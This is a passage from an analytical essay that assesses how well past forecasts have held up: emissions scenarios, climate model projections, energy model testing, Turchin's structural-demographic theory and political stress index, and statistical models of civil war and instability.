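| CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Warming in 2100 (°C) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

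The new set also uses updated projections of population and income. Income per person in 2100 is 10 to 25 percent lower in most of the storylines, a change in the direction that Burgess and colleagues' results suggested. The most optimistic SSP scenario had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. It allowed about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, while its replacement allows 310 billion.

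President Trump called the change an admission that the United Nations' projections had been wrong. Hausfather, Peters and Forster reply that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome, but that the change also reflects real progress. The average baseline in the IPCC's latest database leads to about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, and a preliminary version of Medium led to 2.8 °C. They therefore attribute about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between RCP8.5 and Medium to policy and technology. They concede that nobody can know what would have happened without them. The average baseline is a rough substitute, because it depends on which runs modelling teams happened to submit.

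Some critics think the new High scenario is still too high. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, from the US think tank AEI, says emissions are unlikely to double or triple this century, and quotes a climate scientist who complained that the draft High scenario still resembled RCP8.5. In the final data, emissions in the High scenario end the century only about a third above today's level, so that objection is now much weaker.

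Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities, call plausibility "a subjective judgment", and say that the Medium scenario should not be treated as the most likely outcome. But people who plan flood defences or power grids still have to decide which scenario to prepare for, and many will probably pick Medium, much as others once picked RCP8.5.

### Seventeen temperature projections

Physical climate models rest on the firmer principle that the planet warms when it absorbs more energy than it radiates into space. The simplest models of the 1970s calculated this balance for the Earth as a whole. Later ones divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculate how heat, air and water move between the cells.

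In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues collected projections published between 1970 and 2007. They excluded the 2007 projection from the main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it, leaving 17. They compared the warming each projected with observations from the year of publication until 2017, or until the projection ended, so all the data were out of sample. Ten were consistent with the observations, four projected too much warming and three too little. Nordhaus's 1977 projection was one of the four that were too warm.

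A climate model can miss because its physics is wrong or because someone gave it the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given amount of forcing:

implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is the warming expected by the time the concentration doubles. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

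The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988. His team called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible of its three scenarios. Scenario B overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54 percent, but it also assumed that forcing would rise 27 percent faster than it did, largely because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons. Halocarbons include the CFCs that DICE's 1992 baseline also overestimated. For the forcing it received, the model warmed roughly 21 percent too much (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error.

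The rise from 10 to 14 makes the correction look more helpful than it was. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
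| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

On the second test, the later projections in the table do better and the earlier ones do worse. Several models from the 1970s left out the time oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two mistakes partly cancelled. This is why Mitchell's projection passed the first test and failed the second. The second test is also easier to pass in one respect, because past forcing is not known exactly and this uncertainty widens the range in which a model counts as consistent.

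A forecast of no change is a weak baseline when the world is already warming. It was a fair one in the 1970s, when many scientists thought the planet had been cooling for decades and extending the recent trend would have predicted the wrong direction. The models correctly predicted warming, which is strong evidence for their physics. For projections from the 1990s, a straight line through the previous twenty years would have been a harder baseline to beat, but the study did not include one.

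Its data also stop before the record heat of 2023 and 2024. Including those years would move the observations closer to projections that ran slightly too warm, such as Scenario B, and further from those that ran too cool. But two hot years change a thirty- or forty-year trend only slightly, so they are unlikely to overturn the overall result.

### Why the physics did better

Most of the 17 projections overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. The same chain of models has done well at predicting how temperature responds to forcing, but has been less reliable at predicting how much society would emit.

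The comparison slightly favours the climate models, because they were judged on what they would have projected with the right inputs. But wrong inputs do not explain all of the difference, since Millner and McDermott gave DICE's growth model the true labour force and it still usually failed their test.

A better explanation is that the physics stays the same. A given amount of forcing had much the same effect in 2010 as in 1970, whereas the link between economic growth and coal use changed as China industrialised and solar power became cheap. Projections can also lead governments to change their policies, but they don't affect how the atmosphere responds to forcing. Average global temperature is easier to forecast too, because local errors can cancel out. We can learn little from the 17 projections about how well models forecast rainfall in a particular region, which may matter more to the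 people living there.

### How to test an energy model

Wilson and colleagues reviewed six ways to evaluate process-based IAMs.

| Method | What modellers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Run the model over past years | The future may work differently |
| Near-term observation | Compare old projections with what followed | A few years may say little about long-term trends |
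| Stylised facts | Check for broad patterns, such as richer countries using more energy | Hard to trace the cause of a mismatch |
| Model hierarchy | Compare a complex model with a simpler one | Simple models answer fewer policy questions |
| Model comparison | Give several models the same assumptions | Models may share the same mistakes |
| Sensitivity analysis | Vary the inputs | Cannot reveal errors in the model's structure |

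Historical simulations come closest to the tests that climate models have passed, but few teams have run them worldwide. Most cover one sector or region, such as US energy demand from 1960 to 1990 or transport in western Europe from 1970 to 2003. In the regional examples Wilson and colleagues list, the modellers revised their assumptions after the simulation to reduce the error. This may improve the model, but the same data can no longer provide an out-of-sample test. In the transport study, several combinations of settings reproduced history about equally well, so the modellers could not tell from the fit which was right.

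Wilson and colleagues argue that evaluation does not make these models better at predicting the future, since modellers did not design them for that. Some models assume that decision-makers know all prices a century ahead, so that the model can find the cheapest route to a climate target. Nobody should expect such a run to resemble history. This defence works for mitigation scenarios but is much less convincing for baselines, which are supposed to show what would happen without climate policy. If baseline emissions are too high, they exaggerate both the warming that a policy would prevent and the emissions cuts needed to reach a target.

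One proposal is to judge models by whether they suit the question, whether people can interpret the results, whether users find them credible and whether they help with real decisions. A model could meet all four criteria and still forecast less accurately than a naive baseline such as a straight-line extrapolation.

Comparing old projections with new data has shown that the models repeatedly underestimated the growth of renewable energy, even in scenarios with strict climate policies. Checks against broad historical patterns had not revealed this error because the projected growth looked normal for a new energy technology.

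## Structural-demographic theory and the forecast of unrest for 2010 to 2020

The emissions scenarios assumed smooth growth and left out political breakdowns such as the Arab Spring. Structural-demographic theory is an attempt to explain and predict such breakdowns. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set it out in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), a study of crises such as the English Civil War and the fall of China's Ming dynasty. Peter Turchin, an ecologist at the University of Connecticut who had modelled predator-prey cycles, later turned the theory into equations. He calls this kind of work *cliodynamics*, after Clio, the Greek muse of history.

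In a farming society, the process begins when population grows faster than harvests. Food prices rise, real wages fall, and people without land move to the towns. Cheap labour enriches landowners and employers, so more families can claim a place in the elite, but the number of high offices hardly grows. Turchin calls this surplus of claimants *elite overproduction*. Meanwhile, the state has to pay for a larger army and bureaucracy while its subjects resist higher taxes. Eventually the state runs out of money, and frustrated members of the elite lead discontented commoners against it. Years of violence reduce both the population and the elite, and the process starts again. Turchin calls this sequence a *secular cycle*, and in farming societies it lasts two to three centuries.

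Harvests no longer limit population in rich countries, so Turchin's modern version of the theory begins with an oversupply of labour from a baby boom, immigration or jobs moving abroad.

### Pressures and triggers

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, because pressure builds slowly over decades until a sudden event releases it. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin 2013) gives, as an example of a trigger, the Tunisian fruit seller who started the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. The theory covers only the pressure, because triggers may be impossible to predict. When protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread across the United States, Turchin (2020) pointed out that police had already killed 400 people that year, and that nobody could have known which death would start a national revolt.

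Separating pressure from triggers is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If pressure is high and nothing happens, the trigger may not have come yet. Turchin added that the Floyd protests could end the next day or escalate. A fair test therefore has to count events over several years, using a measure chosen beforehand.

### The Political Stress Indicator

Turchin measures the pressure with the Political Stress Indicator (PSI), which he adapted from Goldstone:

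PSI = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Each factor is itself a product of two or three terms.

| Factor | Terms | US data |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | 1 / w, where w is workers' pay divided by GDP per person | MeasuringWorth, an economic history database |
| | Share of people living in cities | *Historical Statistics of the United States* |
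| | Share of people aged 20 to 29 | Census Bureau |
| Elite mobilisation potential | 1 / ε, where ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person | None; calculated from wages |
| | e / s, where e is elites per person and s is government jobs per person | None for e; s assumed constant |
| State fiscal distress | National debt divided by GDP | Treasury |
| | Share of people who distrust the government | Pew surveys, from 1958 |

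Because the factors multiply, moderate changes add up quickly. If all three rise by 25 percent, the index nearly doubles:

1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.95

If each of the three pressures rises by 25 percent, the index nearly doubles, whereas an average of the three would rise by only 25 percent. A rise of 10 percent in each of the seven terms also nearly doubles the index. Multiplying makes sense if each pressure makes the others more dangerous, so that angry workers are less dangerous when the elite is united and the state is solvent. But Turchin assumed this form and did not estimate it from data. The index has no natural units and no known level at which a society breaks down, so only its rise or fall is meaningful.

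A single term can also cause most of a rise in the PSI. US national debt grew from roughly 55 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 100 percent in 2012, which by itself raises the PSI by about 80 percent. Most of that increase came after the financial crisis of 2008. Turchin reports that the PSI began rising after 1980 and grew very rapidly after 2000, so part of the rapid growth reflects one financial shock.

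### An elite that nobody counted

The elite factor contains no count of elites. Turchin calculates their numbers from wages, on the reasoning that cheap labour helps employers and lucky commoners get rich:

yearly change in e = 0.1 × (1 − w) / w

ε = (1 − λw) / e

Here both w and e are scaled so that their average for 1927 to 1940 is 1, and λ is the share of people in the labour force. The second equation divides whatever workers do not receive among the elites. Putting it into the elite factor, and leaving out the constant s, gives:

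elite mobilisation potential = e² / (1 − λw)

The number of elites is squared because more elites means more rivals for each office and a smaller income for each rival. Suppose relative wages (w) fall to 0.8 and stay there, so that wages again keep pace with GDP per person. The elite share then grows by 0.025 a year, from 1 to 1.75 after thirty years. This triples the elite factor, and therefore the PSI, although relative wages, debt and public trust have not changed. Once relative wages have fallen below their old level, the model forecasts rising pressure almost whatever else happens.

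Turchin calculated that the elite share had roughly tripled since 1980, and he compared this with data on wealth. The share of households worth more than a million dollars, adjusted for inflation, rose from 2.9 percent in 1983 to 6.3 percent in 2007. The share worth more than five million rose from 0.29 to 1.26 percent. The first share roughly doubled and the second more than quadrupled, so his estimate falls between the two. But economic growth raises more households above a fixed threshold even if the elite's relative position doesn't change.

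He also cites the number of candidates for Congress, which rose from 1,424 in 2000 to 2,205 in 2010. Most of that increase came between the 2008 election, which had 1,545 candidates, and the 2010 election. The number then fell to 1,962 in 2012. A slow build-up of frustrated elites should produce a smoother rise, so the jump fits the Tea Party revolt of 2010 better.

Turchin fitted a statistical model of wages to US data from 1927 to 2012. GDP per person alone explained 73 percent of the variation. Adding the balance between labour supply and demand raised this to 93 percent, and adding the minimum wage, as a stand-in for the elite's attitude to workers, raised it to 98 percent. He then chose a five-year delay to make the model's turning point match the one in the data. With that delay, the model also reproduced smaller ups and downs after 1980 that he had not tried to match. The fit is good,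 but he didn't hold back any data to test the model out of sample.

Turchin expected demand for labour to stagnate until 2020 and the growing surplus of workers to keep depressing real wages. Instead, US unemployment fell after 2012, reaching 3.5 percent in late 2019, its lowest level in fifty years, and real wages rose in the second half of the decade. The index uses wages relative to GDP per person, which may still have fallen. But the labour surplus that was supposed to lead to unrest had largely disappeared before the protests of 2020.

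### The letter to *Nature*

In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists for their forecasts for the next ten years. Turchin replied in a short letter, published on 4 February, that western Europe and the United States could probably expect "growing instability" over the coming decade.

This forecast gives a place, a period and a direction of change, but no quantity, and the letter did not define what would count as instability. Later accounts also give a later date. *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem* (Chan, 2020) describes a forecast of upheaval beginning around 2020, and Turchin himself wrote in a 2017 blog post that the 2010 prediction was about the 2020s. If the 2010s had been calm and the 2020s violent, the forecast would have been wrong as originally worded but right as later described.

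Turchin (2020), in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, says he already had a complete computer model when he wrote the letter, and that its results for the United States frightened him. He published the full model three years later. There is no reason to doubt this account, but outsiders cannot check what the 2010 version projected. The PSI curve he published used data up to 2011 and projected only the years after that.

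### Ten times as many events

Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked the forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*. They used the Cross-National Time-Series archive, which covers some 200 countries and sorts domestic conflict into eight types of event. They chose demonstrations and riots because the other types, such as revolutions and purges, are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. A demonstration is a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people against the government or its policies, and a riot is a violent clash involving more than 100 people.

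Turchin and Korotayev's data ran from 1946 to 2018. In the United States both series peaked in the late 1960s, stayed low until 2010 and then rose roughly tenfold. Peaceful demonstrations after 2010 were five times as frequent as riots, whereas riots had dominated the 1960s. Britain's earlier peak came in the early 1980s, but its curve after 2010 looked much the same, as did those of France, Italy and Spain. They left out Germany because reunification complicates its figures. They concluded that the models had accurately predicted what happened in the United States and Britain.

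The forecast was certainly right about the direction of change. Riots had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so two naive baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues", would both have failed. Turchin and Korotayev contrast their forecast with Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argued that violence was in long-term decline. That comparison is less convincing, because Pinker's book is mostly about war and murder over centuries, and most of the events that increased after 2010 were peaceful.

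A low starting point also made a rise more likely, because when a country has hardly any riots, the number can't fall much further but can easily grow tenfold.

### A measure chosen afterwards

The choice of events matters. Two years after the letter, Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, presented a database of 1,590 American events in which at least one person had died. He left out peaceful demonstrations because he considered them "part of the normal functioning of a democratic society" and so not instances of instability. By that definition, about five in every six of the events recorded in the United States after 2010 would not count.

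The same article also undermines the claim that the forecast went against the trend. Riots had been declining, but Turchin wrote in 2012 that lethal political violence overall had generally been rising since the 1950s, mainly because of terrorism and, later, shooting rampages. Anyone who extrapolated from that rise would also have forecast growing instability.

A large number of orderly marches is weak evidence of the pressures the theory describes, which end in revolution and civil war. However, both articles state their definitions, and riots counted on their own did increase. In a richer society, these pressures might even cause a shift from violent to peaceful protest.

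Event counts also depend on what newspapers print. To check this for his own database, Turchin compared two collections of American riots, one that the historian Paul Gilje had compiled and one from the archive of a Connecticut newspaper, the *Hartford Courant*. The first held 538 riots and the second 307, but only 115 appeared in both. If the two were independent samples, the true total would be about:

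538 × 307 / 115 = 1,436

Together they included 730 riots, about half of that total. The database's coverage of lynchings was much worse, with 451 victims for 1882 to 1964 compared with at least 4,745 in official statistics. Turchin concluded that nobody should use the database to compare distant periods.

The Cross-National archive, which draws on *The New York Times*, has similar problems, as its compilers acknowledge. Turchin and Korotayev compared its riot counts with Turchin's database and found the same broad rises and falls between 1920 and 2010. That is reassuring for the 1960s, but the comparison covers only riots and ends in the year the forecast begins. One of Turchin's readers asked why the curve was flat around 2003, when huge crowds marched against the Iraq war. A few huge marches count for less than many small ones, and smartphones and social media have made small ones much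 easier for reporters to find. This could explain some of the tenfold rise, though probably not all of it.

### The cycle that also pointed to 2020

Turchin had a second reason to expect unrest around 2020. American political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and he attributes this to a *fathers-and-sons cycle*, in which people who have lived through civil conflict try hard to avoid another. Their children grow up in peace, lack their parents' fear of conflict and are readier to fight. The cycle takes about two generations, or roughly fifty years.

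This is a different mechanism from the PSI, and Turchin says it is not part of structural-demographic theory. The evidence for it is also thin. There are only three evenly spaced peaks in one country, the peak expected around 1820 is missing, and the cycle does not appear in Chinese records. In the 2012 article he called the next peak, in 2020, "a simple projection, rather than a scientific prediction".

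Turchin and Korotayev say the 2010 forecast rested on the PSI alone. They add that the shorter cycle would only have made matters worse and did not change the direction of the forecast. But the Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, which discussed the letter soon after it appeared, described its argument as being about a predictable fifty-year cycle. Someone who knew nothing about wages, elites or debt could have reached the same date by adding fifty to 1970. The events of the 2010s therefore could not distinguish Turchin's main theory from the rule of thumb that unrest recurs every fifty years.

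Turchin and Korotayev write that a forecaster should measure the pressures rather than count the years since the last outbreak. Less than two years earlier, however, Turchin had responded to riots in Paris with a post titled *The 50-year Cycle of Political Violence Strikes Again*, noting that they came almost exactly fifty years after May 1968.

### Five countries, one wave

The similarity of the five curves may be the most awkward result in the study, though it looks like strong support, because France, Italy and Spain had no model and only the United States and Britain had fitted ones. *Modelling Social Pressures* (Ortmans and colleagues, 2017) applied Turchin's formula to Britain seven years after the letter. The data used for scoring stop in 2018, which left only about one year to test the British model.

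If local pressures determine when unrest breaks out, it should not break out at the same time in countries with different wages, debts and elites. Before 2010, unrest in these countries peaked in different decades. A shared cause more easily explains why the timing later coincided. All five countries went through the financial crisis and its aftermath, and their citizens began using social media at about the same time and watched the Arab Spring. Korotayev has himself published several studies of a worldwide wave of unrest that began in 2011.

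The two researchers partly concede this. They write that modern countries are too closely connected for their cases to be truly independent, and they list foreign revolutions and world food prices among the influences that the PSI omits. They could answer that a shared shock causes unrest only where pressure already exists. Testing that would require comparing countries where the PSI was rising with countries where it was not.

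In *Political Stress Index of Poland*, Stachowiak and Pasek (2024) calculated the index with recent Polish data and found no appreciable current stress. A simulated version, run on partial historical data, closely matched the fall of communism. But in the autumn of 2020, hundreds of thousands of Poles demonstrated against a near-total ban on abortion, in the country's largest protests since 1989. The index missed this unrest if demonstrations count as instability, as they did when the forecast for the United States was scored. Counting only deadly violence would make the index correct for Poland, but it would also remove much of the forecast's success in the United States.

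### What critics dispute

Many historians doubt that general laws of this kind exist, and point out that records of ordinary people's lives are too patchy to support precise curves for distant centuries. Henrik Urdal, a political scientist, compared many countries in 2005 and found no consistent link between population growth and armed conflict. Turchin replies that he would not expect a direct link, because population growth leads to conflict indirectly, through falling living standards and a crowded elite. This reply is consistent with his theory, but it also means that the lack of a direct correlation can't be used as evidence against the theory.

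Elite overproduction is harder to defend, because its meaning changes from case to case. Turchin measured it by the number of rich households and congressional candidates in the United States, but by the number of unemployed university graduates for the Arab Spring. A researcher who can choose between such different groups will usually find a surplus somewhere. In October 2026 *Le Monde* reported sociologists' objections under a headline saying that the idea misses the reasons for young people's anger. According to *Work on Political Instability* on Turchin's website, he used the article to oppose restricting access to universities, a policy that some readers might draw from his theory.

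In *Using AI to Model Future Societal Instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, a group at Oxford, extend existing trends by several decades for the United States, Sweden, India and China. They agree that governments face growing constraints, but they think a looming crisis is less likely than a growing inability to pay for rising social spending out of limited revenue. Rising debt adds to the pressure for revolt in the PSI, whereas they expect it mostly to lead to governments that do less. The next two decades could show which view is closer to the truth, if both sides say in advance how much violence would count as a crisis.

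### Tests on the past

Turchin and Korotayev consider the main test of the theory to be *retrodiction*, which means predicting past events that the theory's builders had not used. They list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They admit that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had built the theory from the same cases, but say that most later tests used new data.

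The formula has varied, however, so each version of the index has passed fewer tests than the list suggests. Goldstone used different equations from Turchin's. For the American Civil War, Turchin multiplied only the mass and elite factors and left out the state. The result was still an impressive match, staying low until about 1840 and shooting up in the 1850s, just before the war.

A list of crises also can't show how often pressure builds up without one. Researchers would need to include periods of high pressure that ended peacefully and periods of low pressure that ended in revolt. Hoyer and colleagues (2025) have begun to look at the first kind. They describe four societies, including early Republican Rome and nineteenth-century England, in which pressure grew and violence began, but reforms prevented a breakdown. These cases mean that forecasters can measure the pressure correctly and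 still not know what will happen.

Larger databases should help, though results can depend heavily on how the data are coded. Turchin and colleagues founded Seshat, a databank that records, in a standard form, features of past societies such as the size of their territory and the number of levels in their administration. In 2019 a team that included Turchin used it in *Nature* to argue that belief in moralising gods arose only after societies had become complex. Critics found that the analysis had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. The team retracted the article in 2021 and later published a new analysis that reached the same conclusion.

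Daniel Hoyer, Samantha Holder and colleagues describe CrisisDB, a related database of 168 crises, in *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (2024), whose abstract appears in *Search Publications* on Peter Turchin's website. They recorded whether each crisis led to consequences such as civil war, epidemics, loss of population or reform. They found no typical crisis. The consequences were not correlated with one another, and a society's size, religion or administration did little to predict them. This limits what anyone can forecast about the course of a crisis, though it does not contradict the theory about what causes one. It is also hard to reconcile with public warnings that a society with high pressure is heading for civil war.

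### The 2020s so far

Turchin made his clearest forecast after several people challenged him to give numbers. In *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* (January 2017), he predicted that political violence in the United States would exceed two thresholds, using the definitions from his 2012 database: 100 deadly events in five years, about three times the long-run average, and 5 deaths per million people in five years. He also stated more plainly than most builders of long-range models what would refute his theory. If violence did not exceed these levels by 2025, he wrote, structural-demographic theory "is wrong".

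For a population of about 340 million, the second threshold is about 1,700 deaths. Riots, political killings and public mass shootings appear to have killed several hundred people in the United States between 2021 and 2025. Unless a recount finds far more, the forecast was wrong about deaths.

The forecast may have been right about the number of events, but this would be weak evidence for the theory. Turchin's database includes shootings at schools and workplaces, which he regards as attacks on institutions. One reader of the post estimated that there were already about 70 of these shootings every five years, so a modest increase would bring the count close to 100 even with no riots. Turchin wrote in 2012 that including them was debatable. He thought they might be an early sign of wider violence or might fade without much effect on society.

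He attached two caveats to the forecast in the same post. Surgeons now save many gunshot victims who would have died a century ago, so death counts understate recent violence compared with earlier peaks. A single very large event can also change the total, as in the 1990s, when the 168 deaths in the Oklahoma City bombing produced the whole peak. Both caveats are fair, but he chose the thresholds with them in mind, so they are a poor excuse for a forecast that missed those thresholds by a wide margin.

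Other forecasts for the decade were vaguer and have done better. In 2020 Turchin and Korotayev wrote that the underlying pressures had not eased, that new triggers would follow the killing of George Floyd, and that such periods of unrest usually last 10 to 15 years. The unrest continued after 2020. Supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol in January 2021. In June 2025 Americans protested in more than 2,100 cities and towns, according to Salmagundi. Violence broke out in Paris in October 2026, and several French commentators used Turchin's work to explain it.

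Turchin has since gone further, saying in a November 2025 interview that the United States was in the middle of a revolution. In *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025), he says the country had been in a "revolutionary situation" after 2020, which skilful leaders could have defused, and that "we know which path was taken". "Revolution" here covers much more than "instability" did in his 2012 article, where it meant groups killing people. Neither of his 2017 thresholds measures how far an elected government is rapidly replacing officials and weakening institutions, though such changes may be historic.

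A newer study, Orlandi and Turchin's *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (2025), avoids several of these problems. The researchers calculate the index from the 1990s onwards, project it to 2050 under several policies, and plan to check the results after ten years. This time they have described the model before its results can be checked. Japan is also a hard test because it has been calm for decades, so a forecast of "no change" will be difficult to beat. The remaining weakness is that, with several projections, one may fit whatever happens. The check will be most informative if it uses only the projection whose assumptions came true.

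## Statistical forecasts of civil war, state failure and democracy

Turchin took the terms of the Political Stress Indicator from theory and assumed how they combine. Political scientists who forecast civil wars usually use past cases to choose their indicators and decide how to combine them. They collect data on many countries over many years and estimate how closely a few indicators, such as child deaths or the type of government, correlate with later outbreaks of civil war. To make a forecast, they apply those estimates to the latest values of the indicators or to projections of them.

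The main advantage of these statistical models is the number of cases. World3 covers a single world, and Turchin's forecast for the United States gives one result per decade. Data on 160 countries over fifty years contain thousands of *country-years*, and a model's forecast can be checked against each. Having so many cases also makes it possible to score probabilities. Nobody can tell from one country whether a 10 percent risk of war was correct, but if a model gives that risk to 200 country-years, war should occur in about 20 of them.

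However, this method needs many past examples of the outcome it forecasts. There have been dozens of coups and civil wars since 1955, but no case of people losing political power to AI. Such a model could therefore address that shift only by forecasting outcomes it already covers, such as the failure of a democracy.

### Four variables

Jack Goldstone, who founded structural-demographic theory, is also the first author of the best-known model of this type. He built it with the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counted genocides, civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, and sudden breakdowns of democracy or central government as instability. It found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, which began in only 1.9 percent of the roughly 7,500 country-years at risk.

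Because these events are rare, the group borrowed the case-control method from medicine, where researchers compare people with a rare disease to similar people without it. For example, if instability began in a country in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, they picked three other countries in the region that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they were in 1967. This gave them 117 onsets and 351 stable cases, with every indicator measured two years before the onset. They repeated the draw three times.

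They tried a long list of variables and kept four.

| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Type of government | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Conflict nearby | Four or more neighbours with armed conflict, against fewer | 22 times higher |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against the 25th | 6.6 times higher |
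| State-led discrimination | Against at least one minority, against none | 1.9 times higher |

A partial democracy holds competitive elections that are not fully free, or lacks well-established ways for people to take part in politics. Factionalism is winner-take-all competition between uncompromising blocs, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup.

The model gives each country-year a score, and the group set the cut-off so that the model misclassified onsets and stable cases at the same rate. It classified about 82 percent of each correctly. With indicators measured four years in advance, accuracy fell to 75 percent.

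Neural networks gave no substantial improvement over the simpler model, and a model using ten variables from an earlier study of civil war, including income, mountains and oil exports, classified only 71 percent of cases correctly. The comparison with the ten-variable model is a little unfair, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their variables to fit these same cases.

Several ingredients of the PSI, including urbanisation, public debt and demography, were among the variables that added nothing. This counts against structural-demographic theory but does not refute it, because the theory concerns pressures that build up over decades, and few of the 141 episodes happened in rich democracies. The importance of factionalism also fits Goldstone's older view that rebellions succeed when elites are divided.

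The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the factionalism rating partly measures violence, because raters take account of low-level clashes such as attacks on voters. The model would then be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of government type hardly changed. This answers Vreeland's objection well, but people who rate a country's politics years later may already know that a civil war followed, which could influence their ratings.

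### Why most alarms are false

The share of a model's warnings that come true depends on how common the event is, so it need not be 80 percent even if the model is 80 percent accurate. The table shows the same model, which correctly classifies about 80 percent of onsets and 80 percent of stable cases, applied to two groups of 1,000 country-years. Onsets make up a quarter of the first group, as in the case-control sample, and 1.9 percent of the second, as in the real world.

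| | Case-control sample | Real world |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 250 | 19 |
| Onsets with a warning | 200 | 15 |
| Stable cases | 750 | 981 |
| False alarms | 150 | 196 |
| Share of warnings that come true | 57% | 7% |

The second column has so many stable cases that a 20 percent error rate among them produces false alarms that far outnumber the few real onsets, even though the model is no worse than in the first column.

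Goldstone and colleagues' own test gave almost exactly this result. They imagined an analyst who used the model each year from 1995 to 2004, estimating it only from earlier data and warning about the riskiest fifth of countries. The analyst would have warned of 18 of the 21 onsets of instability, but would also have raised 233 false alarms, so only 7 percent of the warnings would have been correct. Each year, the analyst would have named about 25 countries, and instability would have begun in about two of them.

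The model classified 81 percent of the 1,246 country-years correctly. Someone who always predicted stability would have been right 98 percent of the time but missed every crisis, so the comparison mostly shows that simple accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. Countries with a warning had a 7 percent chance of instability, compared with 0.3 percent for those without one. The warnings could therefore help a government decide where to send more diplomats, but they would hardly justify sending troops.

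Shorter periods make the problem worse, because an event that begins in 2 percent of country-years begins in less than 0.2 percent of country-months. *The Next Generation of Crisis Prediction* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) describes monthly forecasts up to six months ahead as highly accurate, but readers can't tell much from that description without knowing how many warnings came true.

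### An unusually good decade

The test for 1995 to 2004 was not fully out of sample. The researchers estimated the model's weights from earlier data, but they had chosen its four variables using data up to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets were missing from that data. The model put three of those four countries in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are very few.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power had varied a great deal over time and had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues used for their test. It did relatively poorly in more recent years, partly because the Arab Spring uprisings broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly low-risk. The uprisings did not explain the whole decline.

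Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. Millner and McDermott found a similar result when they tested DICE's growth model, which forecast well after the Second World War but poorly before it. Having thousands of country-years of data reduces errors due to chance, but it helps much less when the underlying relationships change, because the forecasts for all the cases can then be wrong at once.

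### Armed conflict to 2050

The Task Force model forecasts two years ahead. Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues (2013) at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) tried to forecast armed conflict forty years ahead in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*. PRIO describes forecasting as the hardest possible test for theories of civil war on its project page, *Conflict Prediction*.

Hegre and colleagues' model places each country in one of three states each year: no armed conflict, minor conflict, or major conflict with more than 1,000 deaths a year. They used data for 1970 to 2009 to estimate how the chance of moving between these states depends on population, infant mortality, age structure, education, oil, ethnic divisions and conditions in neighbouring countries. For later years, they took projections of population and education from the United Nations and a research institute in Austria. The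 simulation drew each country's next state at random using the estimated chances, updated its conflict history and the conditions around its neighbours, and then repeated the process for the following year. A country's forecast risk is the share of simulations in which it is in conflict.

Two chances largely determine how common war is in such a model. Over the long run, ignoring the difference between minor and major conflict:

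share in conflict = chance of onset / (chance of onset + chance of ending)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 percent of peaceful countries enter a conflict each year and 12 percent of conflicts end. The share of countries in conflict then settles at 2 / (2 + 12), or about 14 percent. If better schooling and health cut the yearly chance of onset to 1 percent, the share falls to 1 / (1 + 12), or about 8 percent. The actual forecast is for a similar decline in the share of countries in internal conflict, from about 15 percent in 2009 to 7 percent in 2050.

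This is only partly a coupled-system model. Conflict in one year raises the risk for later years and for neighbours, but it does not change population, child deaths or schooling, which follow projections set in advance. Yet two of the researchers, Hegre and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, later wrote with a colleague that war destroys health systems, raises infant mortality and keeps children out of school. The model leaves out this feedback, so a country can spend ten simulated years at war without falling below its projected level of schooling.

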